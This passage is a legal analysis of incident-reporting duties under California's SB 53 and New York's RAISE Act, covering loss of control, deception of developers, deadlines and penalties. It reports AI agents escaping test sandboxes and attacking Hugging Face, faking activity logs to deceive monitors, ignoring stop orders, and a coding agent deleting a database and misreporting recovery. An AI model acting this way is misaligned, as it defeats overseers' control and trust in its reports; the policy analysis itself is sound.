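Neither statute defines "loss of control" or specifies whose control matters. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model evading the control of its "frontier developer or user", so the deployer's control should count too. The deployer is often the only party that can stop an agent in the middle of a task.

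"Loss of control" could require that the model escape or resist, or only that the people in charge can no longer direct or stop it. The broader reading seems better because the drafters wrote "evading" in one definition and "loss of control" in the other, and a company can lose control of a model that isn't trying to get away.

Suppose the furniture chain uses an agent to direct robotic forklifts in a warehouse. A worker orders the agent to stop, but the model keeps issuing commands and a forklift breaks the worker's foot. On the broader reading, this is a critical safety incident, because a single injury is enough, even a minor one. If the model had stopped issuing commands but faulty software around it kept repeating the last one, the chain would have lost control of the forklift, though arguably not of the model.

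Nobody lost control of the hospital agent that miscalculated doses and killed 60 patients if it was doing the task the staff gave it and would have stopped when told to. The deaths probably don't count as a catastrophic risk materialising either, because a calculation error isn't on that list. The definition could therefore cover one broken foot but not these 60 deaths. A regulator might argue that a hospital that never checks the doses has no control over the agent, but then almost every harmful mistake by an unsupervised agent would count as a loss of control.

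Causation may also be disputed. This event requires that the loss of control "causes" the injury, while a catastrophic risk requires only a material contribution. If an agent shuts down a substation against its operator's orders and a resident falls on a dark staircase, the loss of control caused the blackout, but a court might not find that it caused the fall.

California has used similar words in its lawsuit against OpenAI. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI admitted it "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". Here "lost control" evidently covers agents that acted without authorisation, which fits the broader reading. But this is weak evidence of what SB 53 means, because the state is suing under other laws. Even on the broader reading, none of these occasions would be reportable as a loss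 of control unless it caused death or bodily injury.

### Deceiving the developer

The fourth part of the definition covers only deception of the model's developer, so it excludes an agent that deceives only its deployer. For example, a bank's agent might move money against instructions and write false entries in the bank's log to hide the transfers. This wouldn't count under the fourth part, because the bank didn't train the model. The drafters seem to have left out deployers deliberately, since they included users when they wrote about evading control but mentioned only the developer here.

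The answer may change if the developer also scans the bank's sessions. If the agent disguises the transfers so that the scanner misses them, it has subverted the developer's monitoring. The case is less clear if the agent writes the false entries to deceive the bank's auditors, and the developer's scanner reads the same log. The word "against" suggests that the deception must be aimed at the developer. A court would have to infer that aim from the agent's behaviour, such as whether it wrote false entries only when the scanner was running.

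The exclusion for evaluations is narrow. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a test of an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model. A researcher asked the model to escape from a sealed-off system and report back. It did, and then also found a way to reach the wider internet. If the model had tricked Anthropic's monitors during the escape, the exclusion would probably have applied, because the researcher had asked for an escape. The exclusion would be harder to apply if the model had tricked them while reaching the wider internet, which nobody had asked it to do.

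The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased" catastrophic risk, but neither statute gives a baseline. The increase could be relative to the developer's previous model or to what the developer believed before the deception. The second baseline suits a warning system better, because a model that gets past a monitor shows that the developer relied too much on that monitor. The content of the deception also matters, because an agent that hides an unfinished spreadsheet from the developer's scanner reveals little about catastrophic risk compared with one that hides an intrusion into a power company.

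### The definition applied to four cases

Two of these cases happened before SB 53 took effect, so the table treats them as if the law had already applied. The table also assumes that every model involved was a frontier model.

| Case | Who ran the agent | Harm | Closest event | Critical safety incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A customer, using Replit's product | Deleted database | Loss of control | No, because nobody was hurt |
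| GTG-1002, reported November 2025 | Attackers posing as ordinary customers | Espionage against a few organisations | Catastrophe | No, because the known harm was far too small |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | Intrusion into another company | Deception | A state official said no, but it is arguable |
| Anthropic, disclosed 30 July 2026 | Anthropic | Intrusions into three organisations | Loss of control | Probably not, because there was no reported injury |

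Replit sells a coding agent built largely on other companies' models. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, wrote that the agent had deleted the live database of an app he was building, after he had told it to make no more changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't recover the data.

Lemkin had arguably lost control of the agent, but losing data isn't bodily injury. The agent made the false statement to Lemkin, not to the company that trained the model, so it didn't deceive the developer. The result would be different if the same agent had deleted a hospital's allergy records and a patient had then been injured by the wrong drug. That one injury would have made the incident a reportable loss of control, if a court accepted that the deletion caused the injury.

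In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each campaign.

Those decisions make it hard to say that the attacks lacked meaningful human oversight, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Anthropic had lost control of how these customers used its product, but the customers still controlled the agent, and no injuries were reported. The people, not the model, deceived Anthropic. A developer could therefore discover that a customer had used its agent to break into several organisations and have no duty to tell either state.

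### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters off, according to KQED. The agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions. About 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

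At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He was right about three of the four kinds of incident. Nobody reported an injury, a loss above $1 billion or a theft of OpenAI's weights. His conclusion is less certain for the fourth, deception.

Later that month, the research nonprofit METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI relied on those logs, so this looks like a deceptive technique against the developer. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had designed this one to elicit hacking, though KQED writes that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation. Hundreds of agents falsified their records during an attack on another company, which is some evidence of an increased risk of a much larger attack.

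OpenAI could reasonably reply that the agents may have faked the logs to get a better score, not "to subvert" its monitoring. It could also reasonably reply that an attack with the filters off reveals little about the models its customers use. The first reply is stronger because the definition depends on the purpose of the deception. The second is weaker because catastrophic risk includes risk from a model's development, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* indicates that one of the two models was already public.

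On this evidence, the attack may well have been a critical safety incident. Snow's statement doesn't settle the question, since he made it before METR's findings were public and a court could disagree with him.

Suppose a security company had run the same agents on the same model, and the agents had attacked Hugging Face in the same way. The agents would have deceived the security company with the false logs. OpenAI would have had nothing to report unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI.

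The incidents Anthropic disclosed later that July are a weaker case for reporting. Engadget says Anthropic's Claude models broke out of their test environments and entered three outside organisations, but it doesn't say the models deceived the company. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover these incidents either.

It isn't publicly known whether either company filed a report with Cal OES anyway. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI itself revealed the attack and that no disclosure rule had required it to. According to KQED, the company also said it had contacted law enforcement and other government authorities, but these may not have included Cal OES. The public can't obtain the contents of incident reports through records requests. CalMatters explains that the reports go to the governor and legislators, possibly with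 redactions. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Where summaries of the definition go wrong

Some press accounts omit deception from the incidents that developers must report. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* says that the law covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and KQED's list is similar. A developer that relied on either would think it had nothing to report until someone was harmed. Mission Local mentions deceptive behaviour but describes all reportable incidents as happening outside an evaluation. In the statute, that condition applies only to deception, so a developer that lost control of an agent during a test would still have to report the incident if the agent injured a technician.

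Other accounts make the definition too broad. Jacobs's *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* treats autonomous cyberattacks and deceptive behaviour as reportable in themselves, which would include a shop's agent lying to one customer about a delivery date. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists all four events but omits the requirement that the deception show increased catastrophic risk.

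For reporting purposes, property damage matters only as part of a catastrophic risk, so it has to exceed $1 billion. Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards For Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025) lists property damage without giving an amount. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also mentions property damage, in connection with stolen weights, but she is describing the whistleblower rules, which have their own definitions.

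### New York's earlier definition

The 2025 version of the RAISE Act used the term "safety incident" and would have covered many more failures by agents. It included known cases of critical harm, which meant roughly 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also included four kinds of warning sign, provided that they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm:

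- a frontier model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested;
- theft, escape or malicious use of model weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

None of these required an injury or required the model to deceive its developer. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified as unrequested autonomous behaviour, a failure of controls, or both. GTG-1002's campaign would have had a good chance of qualifying as unauthorised use. The deletion of Lemkin's database is more doubtful, because wiping an investor's app doesn't necessarily show that 100 deaths have become more likely.

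The old definition wasn't limited to the developer's own controls, so it could also have covered failures of agents run by deployers, such as an agent getting around a bank's limits. The large developer would still have been responsible for reporting the incident.

The bill that replaced this version repealed the whole article and adopted California's four events, without giving a separate reason for changing the incident definition. The simplest explanation is that Governor Hochul wanted New York to match California. Her complaint that the 2025 text was too broad and vague also fits the old definition fairly well, because agents constantly do things that no user specifically requested. If a customer asks only for a refund and the returns agent also books a courier, that is a kind of autonomous behaviour. The condition about increased risk would have excluded the courier booking, but a developer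 would have had to decide whether each more worrying unrequested action met that condition.

### How high should the bar be?

A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". One practical reason is that Cal OES must review every critical safety incident report that a frontier developer submits. If customers ran 10 million agent sessions a day on one developer's models, and one session in a million included an unauthorised action that a broader law made reportable, that developer would submit 3,650 reports a year. At four hours each, reviewing them would take 14,600 hours, or about eight full-time staff.

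A high threshold is also easier for developers to apply. An injury usually leaves a medical record, while a near miss may appear only in a deployer's logs. A start-up that has trained a frontier model has the same duty to report incidents as OpenAI, but far fewer people to investigate them. Newsom's office adds that the legislature can raise the requirements later, because SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

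One argument against a high bar is that it would undermine the purpose of the reports. According to California's findings, they should help the government respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. A capability can emerge well before it injures anyone, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". California already requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, according to KQED, so it would be odd not to require disclosure from a company whose agents carried out an attack.

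Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute because the company decides what outsiders can examine. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to an 18-day period, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta accuses the company of withholding details of dozens of other incidents.

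Senator Scott Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Newsom's expert panel has since recommended wider reporting, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

The argument about workload is much weaker against a rule limited to serious intrusions by developers' own agents. If OpenAI had reported all 80 occasions in the state's lawsuit, reviewing them at four hours each would have taken one person 320 hours, or two months' work. Customers' agents are a harder problem, because there are far more of them and the developer often can't see what they do. A lower reporting threshold could produce thousands of reports about trivial failures and still miss a serious intrusion that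 a deployer never mentioned to the developer.

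## If a customer's agent causes a reportable incident, what must the model's developer do?

The model's developer must report the incident to the state, even if the developer has never heard of the company that ran the agent. In practice this duty is weaker, because the deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident, and neither law requires anyone to tell the developer.

### The duty follows the model

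Both statutes require a frontier developer to report "any critical safety incident pertaining to one or more of ...", regardless of who was running the model. The report must also state whether the incident "was associated with internal use", which would be unnecessary if developers only had to report incidents involving their own agents. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature describes incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's "post-deployment impacts".

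In the forklift accident described earlier, the model behind a warehouse firm's agent ignores a worker's order to stop, and the forklift breaks her foot. If this counts as a loss of control, the company that trained the model must report it, but the warehouse firm and the software firm that built the agent do not have to.

One agent may use models from two developers, for example one to plan routes and another to read camera images. If both are frontier models and both contributed to the loss of control, each developer should report. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. New York's RAISE Act has no similar provision.

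New York's reporting duty may cover incidents outside the state, because section 1425 requires the model to have a connection with New York but not the incident. On a plain reading, a developer that sells its model in Buffalo must tell DIGIT about a forklift accident in Ohio. The developer could object that the Constitution limits New York's power over events in Ohio. DIGIT could answer that the model might ignore an order to stop in Buffalo, as it did in Ohio.

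### When do the deadlines start?

In California, a frontier developer has 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives the developer 72 hours from when it either determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

The second moment, reasonable belief, matters because a developer controls when it makes a determination and could otherwise investigate for six months before deciding anything. Governor Hochul's signing memo of December 2025 mentioned only the determination, so the final text is stricter than the agreement she described. The reasonable-belief test would have no effect if the word "or" let a developer choose the later moment, though a developer might argue that it does. The National Law Review advises developers not to assume they can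 wait for final confirmation.

California's wording is less clear. Suppose a developer learns on 1 June that its model was directing a forklift that injured someone, and confirms on 20 June that the model had ignored an order to stop. The developer could argue that it discovered a critical safety incident only on 20 June and has until 5 July to report it. The state could argue that the developer discovered the incident on 1 June and was still working out how to classify it, so the report was due on 16 June. California's liberal-construction clause and the finding that "timely" reporting is essential support the state's reading, but a developer that knew only of an accident had not necessarily discovered a loss of control.

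Both reporting periods start based on what the developer has actually learned about an incident, not what it should have known. New York's test is what a reasonable company would believe, but only given the facts this developer has learned. So if a model deceives the developer's monitors for two months, the period for reporting the deception normally starts after those two months.

A large company may also dispute which employee's knowledge counts. If the warehouse firm emails the developer's help desk about the broken foot and the email waits in a queue for ten days, the developer might say its safety team knew nothing. The developer would be unwise to rely on that argument, because courts often treat what employees learn in the course of their jobs as known to the company.

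### The 24-hour notice

Both laws set a shorter deadline when a developer discovers that a critical safety incident creates an "imminent risk" of death or serious injury. The developer then has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction. In the forklift case, that could be the local police or a workplace-safety agency.

In New York, this notice doesn't replace the ordinary 72-hour report, according to Infobae, which cites DIGIT's website. SB 53 is a little ambiguous on this point because it makes the 15-day rule "subject to" the 24-hour rule. In California, it is safer to both give the notice and file the report, since a call to the police doesn't send a report to Cal OES.

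The 24-hour rule has an odd gap because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require that harm has already happened. If an agent takes control of a crane and swings a load over a crowd without yet hitting anyone, the loss of control is not reportable because no one has been injured or killed. The developer would not have to call the police under this rule unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth kind requires. Once the load injures one person and continues to threaten the others, the 24-hour rule applies.

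The notice must also be "as required by law". These words probably refer to how and to whom the developer gives notice. A developer could instead read them to mean that the rule applies only when another law already requires the notice, but then the rule would add almost nothing.

### What goes in the report

A developer can report an incident before it completes an investigation. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of the incident, and whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend its report if it learns more, but neither law requires it to. If it later discovers that the same accident has happened at 40 other warehouses, it would probably have to report those as new incidents, but it wouldn't have to disclose what it learns about why the first one happened. DIGIT could change this, because it has the power to consider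 rules requiring "post-critical safety incident information".

A developer may eventually be able to report to a federal body instead. Either state's office can designate a federal rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that chooses to follow that rule satisfies the state's reporting duty. New York would still require a copy of each report when the developer files it with the federal body, but California would not, so Cal OES might not receive a report.

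### How would the developer find out?

Neither the RAISE Act nor SB 53 requires a deployer or agent builder to tell the developer about an incident, and neither expressly requires the developer to monitor its customers' agents. A large developer that promised some monitoring in its framework would have to keep that promise, but a small developer doesn't need a framework.

If the agent uses the developer's API, the developer's servers handle every request, and the developer may keep logs. The logs could show that the scaffold passed on an order to stop and that the model kept issuing commands. They probably wouldn't show that a forklift then hit someone in the warehouse and broke their foot, because nobody typed that into the agent. A developer that handles 10 million sessions a day has no obvious way to identify the one that led to the injury.

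It isn't clear when a developer learns what is in its own logs. A company has arguably not learned of a record that no employee has opened. If a scanner flagged the session and an employee read the alert, the developer has learned whatever the alert described. If nobody read the alert, the state could argue that the scanner is how the company learns about incidents. The developer could reply, for example, that it received 10,000 other alerts that day and nearly all were false.

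This gives developers a reason not to monitor their customers' agents closely. Closer monitoring means more incidents to report, and a developer that does no monitoring may never trigger a reporting deadline.

Developers may also delete the logs they need. If a developer deletes logs after 30 days and hears of an accident on day 20, it has ten days to find and save the right ones. Some business customers protect their secrets with contracts under which the developer keeps none of their text. After an accident involving one of these customers, only the deployer or the agent builder has a record of what the model did.

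A developer that has published its model's weights knows even less, because it has no logs and often doesn't know who its users are. The reporting duty has no exception for open weights, but it rarely starts because the developer is likely to hear of an incident only from a news report, a lawsuit or a user who chooses to write.

Developers can partly fill the gap by contract. A developer could require each agent builder to report any injury within 24 hours, and to make its own customers do the same. Both requirements are needed because the warehouse firm probably bought its agent from the builder and may not know whose model it uses. A deployer may still hesitate to report, since an email admitting that its agent ignored a worker could later be evidence against it. If the deployer breaks the contract, the developer can sue it or cut off its access, but the state can't penalise the deployer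 under either statute.

### Models that someone else has modified

In her memo on signing the original RAISE Act, Governor Hochul addressed incidents involving a frontier model that an "unaffiliated third party" had modified. She promised that a developer's report on such an incident "may describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge". DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* quotes the passage in full.

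The sentence isn't in the final text of section 1422, nor was it in the bill that the New York State Senate received in January 2026. Its absence makes little practical difference, because a developer can still write in its short and plain statement that it doesn't know who changed the model or how, and honestly admitting this is hardly a violation.

The sentence would have been more useful as evidence about who must report. It implied that a developer might file reports on models that others had modified, but it referred to a report "if any", so it didn't clearly require one. Without it, the question is whether a modified model is still one of the developer's own frontier models.

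Suppose the returns firm fine-tunes an open-weight frontier model with very little computing power, and the new version escapes its operator's control and injures someone. The incident probably pertains to the original developer's model, because that developer did nearly all the training and "pertaining to" is a broad phrase. The firm has no duty to report under the own-compute reading. If the original developer had none either, nobody would be required to report an incident involving a frontier model.

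I think the original developer should still report if the fine-tuning removed the model's safeguards, though a court could disagree. The developer has a better argument against reporting in that case. It could say that the incident pertains to the firm's model, since the original would have stopped when told. But a regulator would want to know how easily outsiders can remove those safeguards, and the statutes define deployment to include releasing a model for modification.

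### Reports from the public

The injured worker, her union or the warehouse firm can report the accident directly to either state. WRFA notes that DIGIT may pass such reports to other authorities. Each state's office must review reports from frontier developers, but only "may" review reports from the public.

The forms are also easier for developers to complete than for workers, because both include a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. A worker with a broken foot may know that the forklift did not react to her, but she is unlikely to know which model controlled it or whether that model was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

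A report filed with the state by a member of the public doesn't start the developer's deadline by itself. Neither statute requires the state to forward the report to the developer, and both exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so the developer probably couldn't get it by asking. If an official calls the developer to ask about the incident, the developer may learn enough from the call to start the deadline.

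### A forklift accident, day by day

Suppose the forklift breaks the worker's foot on Monday 1 March 2027, day 0. The warehouse firm's managers learn the next day that the model had ignored her order, but they tell nobody outside the firm. At 9 a.m. on Sunday 21 March, day 20, the developer's safety staff read a detailed newspaper article that names the model and describes the ignored order. The developer sells the model, which is a frontier model, in both states.

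| Day | Event | Warehouse firm | Developer, California | Developer, New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (1 March) | Forklift injures worker | No duty | No duty yet | No duty yet |
| 1 (2 March) | Firm learns why | May report, but need not | No duty yet | No duty yet |
| 20 (21 March) | Developer reads the article | No duty | 15 days begin | 72 hours begin |
| 21 (22 March) | 24 hours have passed | No duty | Notify an authority by 9 a.m. if there is an imminent danger | Same |
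| 23 (24 March) | 72 hours have passed | No duty | Still has 12 days | Report to DIGIT by 9 a.m. |
| 35 (5 April) | 15 days have passed | No duty | Report to Cal OES | Already reported |

Here "no duty" means no duty under the two AI laws. The firm may well have to report the injury to a workplace-safety agency under other rules.

On these facts, Cal OES may not hear of the accident for five weeks, even though nobody has broken SB 53. If the warehouse firm had told the developer at 9 a.m. on day 1, the New York report would have been due on day 4 and the California report on day 16. DIGIT may share reports with other government bodies, so it could send Cal OES a copy on day 23, but it doesn't have to.

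The 24-hour notice depends on whether anyone is still in danger. If the firm switched the agent off on day 0, the immediate danger in that warehouse is over. If the article reports that the firm still uses the agent on its night shift, the developer should notify an authority by day 21. The statutes don't settle whether the developer must give this notice if it knows that 200 other warehouses use the same agent. The developer could argue that the incident was one accident in one building, but the better view is that the incident poses an imminent risk if the same loss of control could easily happen again at any time.

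The dates would change if the article mentioned only "a warehouse robot", because the developer would have no reason to connect the accident with its model. If the developer asked anyway, and the software firm confirmed both the connection and the ignored order on day 27, the New York report would be due on day 30 and the Californian one on day 42. If nobody ever confirmed this, the developer might never have a duty to report. Neither statute requires the warehouse firm or the software firm to answer the developer's questions.

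### What if the scaffold caused the injury?

What the developer must do depends on what happened to the worker's order, because the reportable event is loss of control of the model, not the forklift.

| What happened | Did people lose control of the model? | Must the developer report? |
|---|---|---|
| The model received the order and kept issuing commands | Yes, on the broader reading | Yes |
| The scaffold failed to pass on the order, so the model kept issuing commands | Arguably | Probably, to be safe |
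| The model stopped, but the scaffold repeated its last command | Probably not | Probably not |

In the middle case, the model did nothing wrong, because it never received the order. But the people in charge could no longer direct it, and it kept moving a forklift they wanted to stop. The exclusion for harm caused in combination with other software applies only to catastrophic risk, not to loss of control. The developer could still argue that the faulty scaffold caused the injury, and that failing to send a model a message doesn't count as losing control of it.

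The developer could use API logs to distinguish the three cases. The logs would show a stop order followed by more commands, more commands with no stop order, or no further commands. Without logs, the developer has to rely on the software firm's account, and the firm has an interest in blaming the model.

New York's shorter deadline will bring it earlier warnings than California gets, but also more false ones. Suppose the article on day 20 blames the model, and the software firm's records arrive on day 26 and prove that the scaffold had repeated an old command. The developer had a reasonable belief on day 20, so it had to report to DIGIT by day 23. It can now amend that report. In California it had until day 35, so it can drop the matter and send Cal OES nothing.

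### Penalties

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The New York figures are maximums under the statute, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the fines as "starting at" $1 million.

If each missed report is a separate violation, a developer that fails to report five incidents risks penalties of up to $5 million in California and up to $13 million in New York. Neither law specifies whether a report that is ten days late counts as one violation or ten. A single $1 million penalty is at most about 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue, because the penalties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

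The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up that has trained a frontier model has the same duty to report the forklift accident, but neither statute sets a civil penalty for failing to do so. California might be able to enforce the duty through its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices, because SB 53 leaves other remedies in place.

Neither statute penalises the warehouse firm for failing to report the incident. New York's loosely worded $1,000 daily penalty concerns registration, not incident reports. The state's clause about blaming someone else for the harm might help a large developer if the worker sues it, but it wouldn't excuse a missed reporting deadline, because the violation is the developer's own failure to report.

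In each state, only the attorney general can recover the penalties. IRMI, an insurance reference publisher, confirms that New York's Act gives private parties no right to sue over violations. Both statutes leave other liability law intact, so the worker can still bring any claims that law allows.

Her lawsuit could also reveal a missed report, because her lawyers could demand the developer's emails, which might show its staff knew about the accident months before anyone told the state. In California, a covered employee could report the violation to the Attorney General under the whistleblower rules.

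### Enforcement so far

No company appears to have been publicly penalized under SB 53 for a missed incident report. California's main action against a frontier developer concerns OpenAI's own agents. At the start of October, the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that the state had demanded information about cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI and its models. The department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

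Attorney General Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws, so the court may never decide when a developer "discovers" an incident under SB 53. OpenAI could have to pay much more than an SB 53 penalty, because Bonta wants it to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press.

The state would find it harder to bring the same case over a customer's agent. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta's office calls the Hugging Face attack foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The forklift model's developer didn't choose the warehouse, build the scaffold or supervise the agent.

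New York can't enforce the RAISE Act until 1 January 2027. In November, Attorney General James announced an enforcement unit called the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit (ASSET), which will also help investigators elsewhere in her office assess AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight*. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that the unit was still looking for lawyers in late November, and that states responding to intrusions by AI agents have generally relied on broader consumer protection laws.

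DIGIT may have to decide early on how to treat incidents from the last days of 2026. If a developer first learns on 2 January of an injury that happened on 20 December, the duty to report probably applies, because the developer learned of it after the Act took effect. If the developer learned of it on 30 December, the 72-hour reporting period would end on 2 January but would have begun before the developer had any duty to report. The Act has no transitional rule for such a case, though DIGIT could adopt one.

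## Could the laws be extended to agent builders and deployers?

The California and New York legislatures could extend the two laws to agent builders and deployers, but the agencies that administer the laws probably can't. California is considering large changes, most of which concern companies that train models. One proposed change, wider incident reporting, could still alert the state to many more failures of their customers' agents.

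### California's agencies can only advise

An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the bill covered. Amendments replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Amendments also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, so the legislature narrowed the bill's coverage and removed the easiest way to widen it again.

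The California Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. They concern only three definitions, and the department lists the statute's aim for each. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier, "large frontier developer" to well-resourced developers, and "frontier developer" to developers of frontier models "who are themselves at the frontier". The furniture shop develops no model, so a recommendation to cover it would go well beyond these aims. The statute doesn't require the department to review what counts as deployment or as a critical safety incident.

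The statute's aim for "frontier developer" also bears on fine-tuning. It implies that a company can develop a frontier model without being at the frontier itself. The returns firm, which adds a tiny amount of training to someone else's huge model, is an obvious example. This supports the own-compute reading, under which only the firm's own training counts, but only modestly, because the statute sets this aim for future amendments, not for the present definition.

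The department must also prefer definitions that are simple and that outsiders can verify. A rule that made fine-tuners add up the computing used to build their base model would be complicated and hard for outsiders to verify. If Congress or a federal agency adopts its own definition, the department must follow it as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

### Could New York do it by rule?

Section 1429 of the New York State Senate's text lets DIGIT adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article" and consider additional reporting requirements, but it does not specify who would have to report. DIGIT could argue that this lets it require a bank to report what the bank's AI agents did.

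The argument is weak. The bill's title refers to requirements "for developers", and one of the section's examples is sending DIGIT frontier AI frameworks, which only large frontier developers have. The Attorney General can seek the Act's main penalties only from large frontier developers, so a rule for banks would be hard to enforce.

New York's courts also restrict agencies that make policy under a general power. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down smoking restrictions because a health council had gone beyond filling in details and settled a question on which the legislature had failed to agree. In 2014 the court struck down New York City's limit on large sugary drinks for similar reasons. Deciding whether thousands of businesses that use AI should have safety duties is the same kind of policy choice, and the legislature has so far put the duties only on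 developers.

DIGIT has more freedom to explain the Act's own terms. Its boldest option would be a rule that counts the computing power used to train the base model toward a fine-tuner's total. That would make the returns firm a frontier developer, along with many other agent builders that fine-tune very large open-weight models. A court might well reject the rule, because the Act refers to computing power that "the person has used". DIGIT would normally have to publish its proposal and take comments for 60 days, so agent builders would have some warning.

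DIGIT could reach deployers through developers with much less legal risk. The section expressly mentions information gathered after a critical safety incident. DIGIT could require a developer to report which tools the agent had, who was supervising it and what the deployer had said about the accident. The developer would have a strong reason to write contracts that require deployers to provide this information, and the warehouse firm would have to answer the developer's questions or break its contract.

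From 2028, DIGIT must also produce a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to any part of the Act, including new duties for deployers. Governor Hochul's September 2026 plans for DIGIT's staff and research support affect how well the state can enforce the Act, but not whom it covers.

### What California's experts recommended

California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, cited agents that had worked to defeat AI companies' security protocols. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists the changes he wanted advice on: auditors placed inside frontier AI companies, independent checks of those companies' safety documents, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a definition of critical safety incidents that includes loss of control such as the Hugging Face attack. Newsom was asking about the companies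 that train the models, not their customers.

The state's Government Operations Agency replied with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which it prepared with Cal OES and four outside experts. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026), the Governor's office promises standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, that would include the returns firm, which most people would call an AI company. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a UA.News article relaying the Anadolu news agency, describes narrower standards, for major developers of advanced models while they create those models.

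The narrower description is more likely to match an eventual bill. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the recommendations deal only with catastrophic risk, and few AI companies build anything that could cause a catastrophe. Neither description covers a furniture shop that buys its agent.

| Recommendation | Companies it would probably cover | Effect on a deployer |
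|---|---|---|
| State safety standards and independent testing | Major developers, though the governor's office says "all AI companies" | Probably no duty |
| Proof that the developer can shut its models down, and emergency shutdown orders | Developers of large AI systems | Its agents could stop without notice |
| More incident reporting, within 48 hours | Companies that already report to Cal OES | The developer may ask it questions sooner |
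| Limits on using AI to design AI, and disclosure of the computing used for it | Developers | New models might arrive later |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors and former staff | Frontier developers | Probably no duty |

The shutdown power would affect deployers most. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of a model. An order would take effect immediately, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. For example, they might block a model's access to payment tools and leave the rest running. Halting the whole model could stop the furniture shop's returns and a hospital's appointment system at the same time.

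A shutdown law that binds only developers would also leave a large gap, because a developer that has published its model's weights can't stop other people's copies. By switching off its servers, it can stop only the agents that use the model through its API. If 3,000 companies had downloaded a dangerous model, the state would need power over those companies, or over the cloud firms that host their copies. That would be the strongest practical reason to extend the law to some deployers.

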